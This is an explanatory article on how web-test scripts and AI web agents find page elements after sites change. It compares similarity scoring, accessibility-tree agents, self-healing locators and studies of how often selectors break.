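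The developers also analysed a failure from AliExpress, using a simplified example with four equally weighted properties. A link in the shop's category menu had changed from "Home & Garden" to "Home", and the new menu also had a link called "Home Improvement". Similo chose "Home Improvement", which scored 3.21, over the correct link, "Home", which scored 3.12. Both XPaths for "Home" were slightly more similar to the original link's (0.91 against 0.89 for each), but its text was less similar (0.30 against 0.43).

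The text scores depend partly on length. The two new names, "Home Improvement" and "Home", are both exactly nine edits away from "Home & Garden", but the score measures those edits as a share of the longer text in each comparison. The longer text is "Home Improvement" itself in the first comparison, with 16 characters, and "Home & Garden" in the second, with 13. As a result, the wrong name, "Home Improvement", scored higher than the right one, "Home".

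### When the program should refuse to act

"Home Improvement" won by 0.09 out of a possible 4, which is a weak reason to click on anything. A program can avoid such clicks by setting two limits. If S₁ is the best score and S₂ the second best, it acts only when

`S₁ ≥ τ` and `S₁ − S₂ ≥ δ`

The threshold τ is the lowest score it accepts, and the margin δ is the smallest lead it accepts.

With a margin of 0.10, the program presses the coupon button after the first redesign, when the lead is 0.20, but stops after the label becomes "Redeem", when the lead is 0.04. Stopping there prevents a correct click, but it is reasonable because the gift-card button would have won if the text comparison had given 0.5 instead of 0.6. The margin would also have prevented the AliExpress error, where the top two scores were 0.80 and 0.78 of the maximum, a lead of 0.02. A threshold on the score alone would have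 to be very high to reject that winner.

A margin can't prevent a wrong click when the right element is missing. Suppose the page is still loading and only the gift-card button has appeared. It scores 0.75 and no other element scores close to that, so only a threshold can stop the click. *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* recommends setting a threshold and repeating the search in case the page hadn't finished loading. According to the paper, the threshold is hard to choose because a high one rejects correct matches and a low one accepts wrong ones. To accept a coupon button that now says "Redeem" and still reject the gift-card button, the threshold would have to lie between 0.75 and 0.79.

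The problem is harder when the label has also changed to "Promo code". The gift-card button then leads by 0.16, which passes the margin. A threshold above 0.70 would stop the click, but nobody could pick that number without seeing the new page. The margin protects against errors when candidates have close scores, but the wrong element can be far ahead when several signals have changed together.

The program should require a stronger match when a wrong click would do more harm. If p is the chance that the best match is right, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a wrong click, while refusing has a fixed loss, such as an interruption for the user. If a wrong click is twenty times as bad as a refusal, the program should act only when p is above 95%. A similarity score isn't a probability, so to use this rule, developers would have to collect old and new versions of pages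 and count how often matches with a given score and lead over the next-best match were correct.

After a refusal, the program can wait and search again, ask the user, or pass the page to a language model. A tester may just want an error. Playwright's strictness is a simple version of the same idea. Each element either matches or doesn't, and Playwright stops the action if more than one matches.

Testers have another reason to want refusals. If a developer breaks a button's tag or ID by accident, a tolerant locator may still find the button, and the test will pass. Similo's developers accept that such faults can go undetected because they think most tests of this kind should check whether a user can complete a task, not how the page is built. A tester who also wants to detect faulty markup would need separate tests.

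### The same signals in web agents

Researchers used similar signals in web agents before most were built on large language models. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) trained agents by trial and error on small web tasks, with a reward only at the end. An agent that clicks at random almost never earns that reward. Liu and colleagues put the chance below 10⁻²⁰ on a flight-booking form with more than 200 elements. Training an agent to copy human demonstrations gives it a start, but the agent tends to overfit to the few pages it has seen.

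Their method uses each demonstration to limit what the agent tries. For every action in the demonstration, a program lists the descriptions that fit it, written in a small constraint language:

- `Tag` and `Text` match an element's HTML tag or its exact text, and `Like` matches an element whose text is part of a given string.
- `Near` matches anything within 30 pixels of another element.
- `SameRow` and `SameCol` match elements aligned with another one.
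- `And` combines any of these with a class name.

A workflow is a sequence of such descriptions. At each step, the agent picks a description and then chooses at random among the actions that fit it. When a run earns a reward, the agent becomes more likely to pick the descriptions it used in that run.

If someone had demonstrated a click on the coupon button, the list would include `Click(Text("Apply"))` and `Click(Near(Text("Coupon code")))`. On the redesigned cart, `Text("Apply")` matches both buttons, while `Near` matches the coupon button and perhaps the text box beside it. An agent that practised on such carts could learn from its rewards which description works better. But the language can't express "a button near the words 'Coupon code'", because `And` accepts only a class name as its second condition. One workflow the agent learned for the flight form types the departure city into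 an element that has the class `text-input-pad` and is near text like "From". This combines text and proximity with the sort of class name that a redesign might change.

Workflows guide only the exploration. The successful runs then train a neural network that processes the page and selects the actions. For each element, the network combines the element's own attributes with those of its neighbours on the page (within 30 pixels) and in the DOM, and with any words the element shares with the task. The network learns how much weight to give each of these, whereas Similo uses fixed weights.

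Liu and colleagues compared the full method with the workflows alone and with the same network trained on demonstrations first and then by trial and error. These are the success rates on four of the tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations, then trial and error | Workflows alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form with fields in varying order | 5% | 78% | 100% |
| Form with varying layouts | 99% | 9% | 100% |
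| Checkboxes described by synonyms | 51% | 34% | 94% |
| Tasks in an email inbox | 43% | 3% | 99% |

The workflows did badly on varying layouts because the agent chooses each description without looking at the page, and a description that fits one layout may match nothing useful on the next. They also did badly with synonyms because `Like` compares only characters. The trained network overcame both problems. Across the eleven tasks in this group, the full method beat training that started from demonstrations by an average of 42 percentage points, although the difference on varying layouts was one point.

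On a copy of the Alaska Airlines booking form, the full method earned an average reward of 0.97 out of 1 with one demonstration. An earlier system had reached 0.57 with about 80 demonstrations. These results support using text and proximity to narrow down what an agent tries. They are weaker evidence about how agents handle redesigns, because the agents practised on the same kinds of variation that appeared in the test, mostly on screens of 160 by 210 pixels with 10 to 50 elements.

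A more recent agent, SuperBrowser, scores elements at the moment of clicking. As Mostafa and Saha (2026), in *RunAgent SuperBrowser*, describe it, a vision model draws boxes around the controls in a screenshot, and a language model chooses a box. The software then has to decide which element inside the box to click. It first tries the centre. If the element there isn't clickable or doesn't match the expected label, it samples a grid of points across the box and scores the clickable elements it finds:

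`σ = a · λ · χ`

The factor a is the share of the box that the element covers, and λ measures how well the element's text matches the label. The factor χ gives more weight to controls that open a menu, such as a small arrow beside the words "United States". It rises from 1 towards 3 with the number of clues that the element is such a control, including an arrow symbol and the attribute `aria-expanded`.

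SuperBrowser multiplies its factors, whereas Similo adds them, so a single very low value can eliminate a candidate in SuperBrowser. For dates in a calendar, λ is 0 unless the words match, so even a large overlap can't lead to a click on the wrong day. For an ordinary control, a label that doesn't match only halves the score.

Multiplication would also help in the coupon example. The product of role, text and proximity is 0.82 for the coupon button and 0.17 for the gift-card button, a much wider gap than between 0.95 and 0.75. After the coupon button's text changes to "Redeem", the products are 0.49 and 0.17. If the program can't find the label, both products are 0 and give it no basis for pressing either button, whereas the sum was higher for the wrong one. However, a single failed measurement can rule out the right element. With edit distance, "Redeem" would score 0 and the program would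 choose the gift-card button.

SuperBrowser's formula seems to fall short of its purpose. Even with the largest boost and an equally good text match, the arrow needs about a third of the label's area to outscore the label beside it. Mostafa and Saha say that real arrows typically have 10–20% of the label's area. At 15%, the arrow would score less than half as much as the label. The agent might still click the arrow if the label isn't clickable, since the grid search considers only clickable elements, but then the boost would be unnecessary.

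The scoring also leaves the hardest part of the coupon problem, choosing which "Apply" button to press, to the models. It only compares elements inside one box, so the language model has to make that choice before the scoring runs.

Mostafa and Saha, who both work for the company behind the agent, report that it completed 89.47% of 66 tasks on real websites. That percentage doesn't match a whole number of tasks, since 59 out of 66 is 89.39%. They have not yet run the agent with the scoring switched off, so even a corrected figure would not show how much the scoring contributes.

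## The case for reading the page afresh at every step

A language-model agent may not need a stored locator, because it can read the current page before each action and choose an element from it. If a customer asks the agent to use a coupon, it looks for a coupon box in the cart as it is today, so it doesn't matter that the box was somewhere else last month.

*Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* makes this argument for software testing. The instructions that human testers follow, such as "Click 'Login' button", resemble the task descriptions that agents already work from, and language models contain a good deal of knowledge about how websites usually work. The researchers therefore expect agents to handle small design changes better than test code does. They ran their agents on fixed copies of three web applications, so they didn't measure this.

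### How an agent takes one step

Playwright MCP is a tool that lets a language model control a browser through Playwright. According to Playwright's *Snapshots*, every action on the page returns a simplified tree of its elements. On the redesigned cart, the tree might include these lines:

```
- textbox "Gift card number" [ref=e11]
- button "Apply" [ref=e12]
- textbox "Coupon code" [ref=e15]
- button "Apply" [ref=e16]
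```

Each line gives an element's role, its accessible name and a temporary number. Suppose the agent has already typed the code into `e15`. The model receives the tree and the task, and outputs `browser_click { target: "e16" }`. The software finds the element it numbered `e16` and clicks it. According to Playwright's *Getting Started*, the click then returns an updated tree, which the model uses to choose its next action.

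This step doesn't depend on the cart's ID or on the coupon box being third. But the model still has to tell the two "Apply" buttons apart, and the software may have removed some of the evidence. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a typical clean-up, which drops hidden elements and any element without a number, then adds the goal, the last action, any error message and the web address above the tree. If "Coupon code" were plain text with no number, the clean-up would remove it.

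Containers can disappear too. *Region4Web* explains that BrowserGym, a software environment for web agents, removes all containers that have no properties of their own. In the cart, this would remove the two boxes and leave a flat list like the one above, so the model would have to work out from the order alone which button belongs to the coupon. *Region4Web* instead keeps a container if at least two of its branches have visible content, which would preserve both boxes. It also gives elements numbers that stay the same while a page changes, so an agent can follow an element from one step to the next. A skill that saves the numbers for a later visit will still fail.

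Other agents work from screenshots. PinATA, the better of the two testing agents in *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?*, draws marks over the elements in the image so that the model can refer to an element by its mark. The other agent, adapted from the earlier SeeAct, gives the model a screenshot and a multiple-choice list of elements, with an option for when none of them matches. The model can therefore refuse to act, much as an agent can reject a match whose similarity score is below a threshold, but the model decides without a fixed limit.

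### Which parts of the page agents need

In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) deleted pieces of HTML from successful runs to see which deletions made an agent fail. They wanted a quick way to compare methods of shortening pages, but the results also give some idea of which signals agents use.

They treated each tag, attribute and text as a separate piece. The button `<button value="OK">Submit</button>`, for instance, has three pieces: the tag `button`, the attribute `value` and the text "Submit". Let H be all the pieces of the page at one step, and let f(X) = 1 if deleting the pieces in X makes the agent fail. The minimal failure set is the smallest such X:

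`X* = argmin |X|, over all X ⊆ H with f(X) = 1`

Finding it exactly could take 2^|H| runs, so the researchers used a shortcut. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1) carried out the tasks and reported which pieces were relevant to each action. For a sample of steps, the researchers deleted all the reported pieces and let the agent continue. If it failed in two separate runs, they put pieces back in groups, looking for a smaller deletion that still caused the failure. They stopped when putting back any one piece would have prevented the failure.

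They did this on two benchmarks. WorkArena consists of office tasks on ServiceNow, a business software platform, and WebLinx scores single actions on saved pages. The sets were small, averaging 1.9 pieces on WorkArena and 1.5 on WebLinx, and most contained only one piece.

The table shows how many of these sets included each kind of piece, with counts converted from the paper's percentages. It lists the five most frequent tags and attributes, and a set can be counted more than once.

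| Kind of piece | WorkArena (59 sets) | WebLinx (42 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 18 | 25 |
| Tag | `select` 8, `span` 5, `a` 4, `td` 3, `input` 3 | `a` 3, `button` 2, `div` 2, `input` 1, `h2` 1 |
| Attribute | `value` 13, `id` 10, `class` 6, `selected` 3, `onclick` 2 | `href` 7, `value` 3, `class` 3, `aria-label` 3, `data-testid` 2 |

Agents needed text most often on both benchmarks, which fits the case for using it to identify elements. The `role` attribute doesn't appear, but tags such as `select` (a drop-down list), `a` (a link) and `button` imply a role. Agents also needed to know the state of the page, such as which option was selected.

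More surprisingly, agents needed IDs and class names, which are among the things that break selectors. But reading an ID afresh is safer than storing it, because a new ID may be as informative as the old one. If a shop changed a button's ID from `coupon-apply` to `promo-submit`, a stored selector would no longer match, but an agent reading the new ID could still guess what the button does. A machine-generated ID like `ow28` wouldn't help the agent.

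The experiment can't show whether agents use proximity, because the researchers deleted pieces of the page but never moved them. The counts also don't distinguish between necessary text that belongs to the target itself and necessary text in a label beside it.

There are only 101 sets, and they come from what the agents reported using. In a second attempt on WorkArena, the researchers also deleted pieces that a search program found and pieces near the target in the DOM. This gave 94 usable sets instead of 59, which suggests that the agents relied on more than they reported.

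### What it costs to keep rereading

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies usually charge by the token. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), a companion study on WorkArena, found that an agent read an average of 6,720 tokens per step when it received the accessibility tree and 56,653 when it received HTML. Over 15 steps, that comes to about 100,000 tokens for the accessibility tree and 850,000 for HTML.

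The shorter accessibility tree isn't always good enough. GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, completed 73% of tasks with HTML but only 56% with the tree. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b completed 46% with the tree and 28% with HTML, where it more often named elements that didn't exist.

If the model makes up an element number that isn't on the page, the browser returns an error, as it does when a selector matches nothing. But if the model chooses `e12` instead of `e16`, the browser presses the gift-card button and reports no error. So an agent that rereads the page can still act on the wrong element, and whether it does depends on the model's judgment instead of a selector.

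Reading the page at every step also takes time. In the study of observation reduction, Enomoto and colleagues measured 65.7 seconds per step on WorkArena when a large open model, Qwen3.5-122B, read the full HTML. By comparison, Similo finds an element in about three milliseconds. Enomoto's team cut the time per step to 30.2 seconds by using a program to shorten the page first, but the agent then kept only 84% of its original success rate.

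An optimiser developed that program with the goal of discarding at least 80% of the page while keeping the pieces in the minimal failure sets. The program keeps interactive elements and elements that share a word with the task or earlier actions. It also keeps attributes such as `id`, `name`, `role` and `aria-label`, but deletes class names, even though a few of the sets contained them.

Small costs per test add up when a company runs thousands of tests. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (Pasupuleti, Bayyavarapu and Tyagi, 2026) reports model costs of 3 to 15 cents per test for its own testing system, which would come to $135 to $675 a month for 4,500 tests. *Beyond LLM-Based Test Automation* (Joseph, 2026) estimates $1,350 for the same number with Browser Use, an open-source agent, running on Claude. Joseph was arguing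 for a method without model costs, and both totals are estimates rather than actual bills.

Testers also worry that the same test can give different results on the same site. Pasupuleti and colleagues saw results vary by 15% between runs of identical code, though they mainly blame network delays and server start-up times. Language models also add some variation. In *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?*, the researchers used GPT-4o at its least random setting and still expected slight differences between answers.

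Their agents also made many mistakes. PinATA reached the right verdict on 61% of 113 tests, not counting cases where it correctly reported a failure but at the wrong step. It wrongly reported a fault in 43% of the tests that should have passed. The experiments date from early 2025, and current models would probably do better, but a test suite with close to that many false alarms would be hard to use.

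An agent's run also leaves little that a developer can inspect or replay, because a record such as "click `e16`" doesn't show why the agent chose that element, and the number is temporary.

### Storing a locator and repairing it

A compromise, which testers call self-healing, is to run an ordinary script with stored locators and search the page again only when one fails. If a 20-step script runs 1,000 times and one locator breaks, this approach needs one search, while an agent that rereads the page at every step needs 20,000 model calls.

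Joseph built a self-healing framework that doesn't use a language model even for the repair. It stores one locator for each element the tests use. When a locator finds nothing within a time limit, the framework deletes it and searches the page for that element, trying ten kinds of locator in order:

1. role and accessible name
2. role alone
3. test identifier
4. HTML ID
5. exact `aria-label`
6. part of an `aria-label`
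7. part of a link's address
8. exact CSS class
9. part of a CSS class
10. visible text

The framework stores the first locator that matches and retries the action. If nothing matches, it marks the step as failed and saves a screenshot. It searches using lists that a developer has written in advance. The lists for the add-to-cart button include the phrase "add to cart" and the class fragment `atb__btn`.

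Joseph puts visible text last because it changes with the language of the site. ROBULA+ tries text early, and its own tests support that choice. The better order may depend on whether the same script has to work on both a shop's French and German sites.

The evidence for the framework comes from one demonstration shop, built for people to practise test automation. The framework found locators for 14 of 17 elements, and the other three needed a login, a completed order or content that loads later. Although Joseph presents the method as based on the accessibility tree, only three of the 14 locators use a role. Six use CSS classes, including `button.cart` for the button that adds a product to the cart.

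To test the repair, Joseph planted a selector for a class that didn't exist, `.product-grid-item-stale`. The framework replaced it in under a second with `.single-products`, another class name. This shows that the mechanism runs, but the page hadn't changed, and a redesign might break the new locator. All 31 test runs passed, but only after Joseph had changed four of the ten tests by hand to deal with problems such as a pop-up that blocked the page.

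The framework also can't search inside shadow DOM, which developers use to keep part of a page separate from the rest of its DOM. On sites with poor accessibility information, it has to fall back on the less reliable locators at the end of the list.

Playwright's self-healing tool, the "healer", does use a language model. According to Playwright's *test agents* documentation, the healer starts when a test fails, repeats the failing steps and looks for equivalent elements on the current page. It then suggests a change to the script and reruns the test until the test passes or the healer reaches a limit. If the healer concludes that the site itself is broken, it skips the test.

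### Repairing only the step that failed

If the tenth step of a script fails, replacing the whole script would throw away nine steps that worked. Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* with TESSARA, a system that uses a language model to write Playwright scripts.

TESSARA first writes a plan in ordinary language, then a separate piece of code for each step. For the coupon, the plan might be to type the discount code, press the button beside it and read the new total. If the code for pressing the button causes an error, TESSARA keeps the typing step, makes a new plan from the current page and rewrites the code from the failed step onward.

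If that doesn't work after several attempts, TESSARA goes back a step, provided it can undo the action. It can clear a text box or close a menu, but it may not be able to undo a form submission, which can change data on the server. In the tests, going back worked for 90% of attempts that started from scrolling and for 41% of those that started from submitting or confirming a form.

TESSARA corrects invalid code in its scripts, checks for errors as each step runs, and finally uses a language model to judge whether the resulting page fits the task. The last check matters because on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 real websites, about a quarter of the scripts that ran to the end still failed at their task. Of all the scripts, 78% ran to the end and 59% achieved the goal.

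The model's judgment wasn't fully reliable either. Dhulipala and colleagues compared it with their own on 150 runs and found that nearly a fifth of the runs it approved had failed.

Linking each step to its code seemed to help. On shopping tasks, the success rate was 77% with the full system, 57% without the link and 65% without the check on each step. However, these tests measure how well TESSARA writes new scripts. Dhulipala and colleagues didn't run finished scripts on redesigned sites. Their sample script for Google Maps finds the search box with the selector `#searchboxinput`, so TESSARA's scripts can depend on exact selectors too.

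### A repair that never starts

These methods can miss a failure like the coupon script's, because the old selector still finds a button on the redesigned page and the click causes no error.

Joseph's framework would therefore do nothing, because it searches again only when a locator finds no element. Even if it did search again, a lookup by role and name would match both "Apply" buttons. Joseph doesn't describe any check that the first locator to succeed matches only the intended element.

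Playwright's healer starts only if the test fails. If the test ends with the click, it passes. If it also checks that the total has gone down, it fails and the healer starts, but the failure appears at that check, one step after the mistake.

Because of the same delay, TESSARA could record the click as a success and the later step as the first failure. It would then start the repair from the later step and keep the wrong click, at least until repeated failures made it go back. By then the script would have submitted the gift-card form, and TESSARA often can't undo that kind of action.

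A program could avoid this by saving the coupon button's role, text and nearby label along with the selector, and computing the weighted score before it clicks. In the earlier example, it would reject the gift-card button at a threshold of 0.8 and could then have a language model read the page again.

The same threshold would also wrongly reject the coupon button after the shop renamed it "Redeem". But that mistake would require only one extra model call, so the program can use a stricter threshold than a program that has to interrupt the customer whenever it is unsure.

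## How often page changes break selectors

The extra work of scoring several signals, rereading the page and repairing scripts is hard to justify if selectors rarely break. Most of the evidence on how often they break comes from software tests, because developers keep tests for years and a project's history records every edit.

### Putting the old locator back

A developer may change a locator in a test because the old one stopped working, or just to tidy up. In *ReproBreak*, Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues (2026) told the two cases apart by putting the old locators back.

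The researchers began with 359 open-source projects that use the browser-testing tools Playwright, Cypress or both. They searched each project's history for commits (saved sets of changes) that removed one locator from a test and added another on the next line. They found 9,572 locator changes of this kind in 211 of the projects.

To check whether a locator change was necessary, they ran the test on the updated application with the new locator. If it passed, they restored the old locator, changed nothing else and ran the test again. They counted a failure on this second run as a real break. If the test still passed, the developer hadn't needed to change the locator.

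One of the breaks comes from angular-slickgrid, a component that displays tables of data. A developer replaced the selector `.slick-header-menu` with `.slick-header-menu .slick-menu-command-list`, which looks for a list inside the menu. The test failed with the old selector back in place.

The researchers could check a change only if they got that version of the application to run, which took a lot of manual work. They therefore tried only the ten projects with the most locator changes, and succeeded with four. They validated 580 of the 1,278 locator changes in those four projects.

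| Project | Validated changes | Real breaks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| angular-slickgrid | 270 | 258 | 96% |
| Koenig, a text editor | 155 | 93 | 60% |
| Open MCT, NASA's mission-control software | 88 | 48 | 55% |
| Playwright | 67 | 50 | 75% |
| Total | 580 | 449 | 77% |

More than half of the breaks come from angular-slickgrid. Without it, the share of real breaks falls to 62% (191 of 310). Even so, developers in all four projects changed locators mostly because they had to.

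The 77% is the share of edited locators that had really broken, so it doesn't measure how likely a selector is to break. Santos de Moura and colleagues started from locators that somebody had edited, which excludes any locator that worked untouched for five years. Suppose a suite has 1,000 locators, and in one year its developers edit ten, eight of which had broken. Then 80% of the edited locators had broken, but only 0.8% of all the locators broke that year.

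The method also misses some wrong matches. If the old selector finds the wrong element but the test passes anyway, the change counts as unnecessary. An unreliable test could cause the opposite error if it fails on the second run for a reason unrelated to the selector.

### Following the same tests from version to version

An older study comes closer to giving a rate. In *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi (2016) studied 453 versions of eight open-source applications. She recorded tests with Selenium IDE on the first version of each application and ran them on the next. She then repaired the broken tests, added tests for new functions and repeated the process for each later version.

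She counted 1,065 breakages, and 784 of them (73.6%) came from locators. Another 15% came from the values in the tests. A test might choose an option that was no longer in a drop-down list, or leave out a field that the form now required. The rest came from pop-ups, page reloads and session time limits.

Hammoudi doesn't give a rate per version, but her figures allow an estimate. The eight applications went through 445 version updates, so an average update caused 2.4 breakages, 1.8 of them from locators. By the last version, each application had between 36 and 57 tests. A typical update therefore broke only a small part of the suite, but the suite needed repeated repairs.

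Her locator breakages divide as follows:

| What the locator relied on | Breakages |
|---|---|
| An attribute, such as an ID, name or class | 474 |
| The element's place in the page's hierarchy | 131 |
| An index, such as the second of several buttons | 116 |
| The element's text | 63 |

Many of the attribute breakages had trivial causes, such as a developer changing the name `submitbutton` to `SubmitButton`. Automatically generated IDs caused some of the others. Hammoudi's table lists a total of 56 breakages from generated IDs, but her figures for the eight applications add up to 86, which would make this the most common kind of attribute breakage.

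We can't conclude from Hammoudi's counts that attributes are the least stable thing to rely on, because she doesn't report how many locators of each kind her tests contained. The recorder may have used attributes most often. In the earlier study that Leotta and colleagues cite, ID-based locators broke far less often than XPaths. Hammoudi also counted each cause separately, so a locator containing a name, a div and an index that had all changed added three to her total.

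Santos de Moura and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Christophe and colleagues, in which conventional locators caused up to 75% of Selenium test files to change every nine commits. That figure is a maximum, and it counts whole files, so a file with fifty locators would count as changed after an edit to one of them.

### What changes on a page

The page a script loads can differ from the one it was written for even if nobody has redesigned the site. Brisset and colleagues list three reasons why two versions of a page may differ: its content varies, the site presents it for another region or language, or the developers release a new version of the site. A script written for a shop's British site may therefore fail on its French site on the same day.

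De Luca, Fasolino and Tramontana (2024), in *Investigating the robustness of locators in template-based Web application testing*, classify layout changes more finely. They describe each change by three properties:

- what changed: a tag, an attribute, an attribute's value, a text or a template tag (a template is a piece of HTML that the site reuses)
- how it changed: somebody removed, modified, inserted or moved it
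- how it relates to the element that the test needs: it may be that element, its parent, a more distant ancestor, a sibling or the template that contains it

A page change can modify an attribute value of the target element, as when the shop renames the coupon button's class, or insert a tag as the target's parent, as when a developer puts a new div around the button. De Luca and colleagues planted 192 such changes in two applications to compare types of locator. They chose the changes to cover as many categories as possible, so their collection doesn't show how common each category is.

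A change that visitors can't see can still break a selector. Many developers use build tools, which turn source code into the files that a browser downloads and often generate class names such as `coupon-apply_x7f3`. The ending can change in a new release even if nobody has edited the button. A selector for classes that begin with `coupon-apply` would still work, but one from a recorder that copies the whole name may stop working after the next release.

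The coupon example shows how different locators respond to different changes. Suppose a script for the original cart, with its three boxes, could find the coupon button in any of four ways:

- by position, with `#cart > div:nth-child(3) > button`
- by class, with the button's full class name, which no other element shares
- by role and name, as a button named "Apply"
- by proximity, as the button closest on the screen to the words "Coupon code"

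The table gives the result after each change, assuming that everything else on the page stays the same.

| Change | Position | Class | Role and name | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer renames the button's class | Right button | Nothing | Right button | Right button |
| The build tool changes the ending of the class | Right button | Nothing | Right button | Right button |
| A developer puts a div around the button | Nothing | Right button | Right button | Right button |
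| The coupon box moves above the delivery box | Nothing | Right button | Right button | Right button |
| A gift-card box appears above the coupon box | Wrong button | Right button | Two buttons | Right button |
| The button now says "Redeem" | Right button | Right button | Nothing | Right button |
| The label now says "Promo code" | Right button | Right button | Right button | Nothing |
| The shop translates the page | Right button | Right button | Nothing | Nothing |
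| A gift-card box replaces the coupon box | Wrong button | Nothing | Wrong button | Nothing |

In the last row, the shop has stopped taking coupons, so a locator should find nothing. The locator by position and the locator by role and name both press the gift-card button instead.

In every row, at least two of the four locators give the correct result, which supports combining them. But the correct ones vary from row to row, and the change a program will encounter isn't known in advance. Translating the page breaks both locators that rely on words, while the traditional selectors still work.

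The number of failures in each column doesn't show which locator is best, because some page changes happen more often than others. The class selector fails only twice, but one of those failures could recur with every release, whereas many shops never translate their pages.

### The missing break rates

Choosing between the columns requires knowing how often each kind of locator breaks in practice. None of these studies measures this for role locators or gives a separate rate for text locators. The closest evidence is the test of ROBULA+, in which far more XPaths broke when the algorithm couldn't use text, but text was only one of several conditions there.

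*ReproBreak* contains some of the data needed to compare how often different types of locator break. Its search covered Playwright's `getByRole` and `getByText` as well as ordinary selectors, and its database stores the old and new locator for every change. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest using it to find out which types break less. To calculate break rates, a researcher would also have to count the unedited locators of each type. For example, if 50 of a suite's 1,000 CSS selectors and 5 of its 100 role locators break, there are ten times as many CSS breaks, but both types break at the same rate of 5%.

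Wrong matches would make such a count less reliable. Hammoudi distinguishes breakages that show up at once, several steps later, or never. In one of her examples, a developer removes a text field from a car-registration form. A test that finds elements by their index then selects "Female" instead of "Male", and stops only later, when an expected warning doesn't appear. If the test hadn't checked for that warning, it might have run to the end, and a study that counts failed tests would have missed the breakage.

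### Why a site's own tests may mislead

Developers' test suites may understate how often an outside agent's selectors break, because developers testing their own site have advantages the agent lacks. They can see a test fail before they release a change, then reverse the change or update the test. They can also add identifiers for the tests to use and run the tests on fixed data in one language.

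Other differences work in the opposite direction. A project's history includes intermediate versions that no customer ever used, and a thorough test suite covers parts of a site that an agent would never visit. The evidence from *ReproBreak* also may not apply to shopping or airline sites, because its four applications are tools for developers and specialists.

Hammoudi wrote her own tests because few of the applications came with any, and she suggests that developers who maintain tests may be more careful about what they change. Joomla, a website management system, had automated tests for its first version, but it averaged about 1.25 attribute breakages per update, compared with 1.0 for the other seven applications combined. This gives no sign that having tests protected Joomla's attributes, though the evidence is weak because the tests covered only the first of 111 versions.

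Time may matter more than any of this. A company's testers usually deal with one release's changes at a time, but an agent may reuse a saved procedure months later, after many releases. If each release broke 2% of a site's working selectors, about a third would be broken after 20 releases.

### Old scripts on live websites

*Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation much closer to an agent's. The researchers took tasks that people had recorded on real websites in 2023 for the Mind2Web dataset and turned them into Selenium scripts. For each element, a program listed possible locators in a fixed order, with the ID first and position last, and used the first one available. The researchers ran the longest script for each of 120 websites in late 2024, about a year and a half after the recordings.

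All 120 scripts failed, but page changes may not have broken all of them. The researchers had built the scripts from saved pages and never ran them on the 2023 sites, so some might have failed even then. In 66 scripts, for example, one cause was a limitation of Selenium, such as treating a covered button as ready. Badly chosen locators contributed to failures in 99 scripts, and 42 contained data that was too specific, such as dates that had passed.

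In the second part of the study, the researchers repaired each script until it passed at least twice, then ran it again about six months later. This time, 98 of the 120 scripts (81.7%) failed. The researchers traced 50 of these failures to minor changes in the interface or the DOM and 24 to fragile locators, so about three-quarters fall in the two categories closest to selector breakage. In another 12 cases, the steps of the task had changed.

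Long scripts fail more often than short ones because one failed step makes the whole script fail. Zhang and colleagues chose the longest script for each site, so their 81.7% failure rate is higher than it would be for a typical task. If a script had ten steps, each with the same independent chance of failing, that rate would mean about a 16% chance of failure per step. Even 16% in six months is a lot for a procedure that an agent is meant to reuse.

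The minor changes often affected attributes that testers consider reliable. Developers altered or removed IDs and even changed `data-testid` attributes. The study doesn't compare types of locator, though, so it can't show whether role locators would have lasted longer.

Frequent breakage is less of a problem if scripts are easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model the code of each of the 98 failed scripts, the error message, a screenshot of the page and a list of the elements marked on it. The model could suggest up to five fixes per script, and for 81 scripts at least one fix got past the step that had failed. The researchers counted any such fix as a successful repair, so one that pressed the gift-card button would have counted as long as the script could continue.

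## Do trained agents and saved skills survive a redesign?

Zhang and colleagues' scripts depended on stored locators. An agent that chooses each element from the current page doesn't store locators, but it can still depend on what it learned from an old version of the site. For example, it may have learned from many examples that customers enter coupon codes in the cart. If the shop moves the coupon box to the payment page, the agent may keep searching the cart. A better locator won't help because the box isn't there.

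To find out how much of agents' fragility comes from selectors, researchers would have to separate the effect of selectors from this broader dependence on one version of a site. Several benchmarks from 2026 partly do this by running the same tasks on changed versions of the same sites.

### Training on one version

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces from different periods of the web. Versions 1 and 2 imitate early websites, with simple HTML, search boxes at the bottom of the page and long articles without a table of contents. Versions 3 and 4 have a more consistent layout. Version 5 looks like a current site, with search icons and pop-up advertisements, and version 6 is plainer.

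The articles, products and tasks stay the same across the six versions, so a difference in success should come from the interface. Pairing each of the 231 goals with each version gives 1,386 tasks. The training set covers 128 goals on all six versions, or 768 tasks, which leaves 103 goals for testing.

The main model, Qwen-3 4B, is a small open model. It learned by behaviour cloning, which means imitating the recorded steps of a more capable agent, the teacher. If h is what the agent has seen and done so far and y is the teacher's next response, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

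`L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | h)]`

where π_θ(y | h) is the probability that the model gives to that response. The response includes the teacher's reasoning, plan and notes as well as its action. The model reads the accessibility tree and doesn't store CSS selectors.

The table shows its success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Trained on | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
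|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
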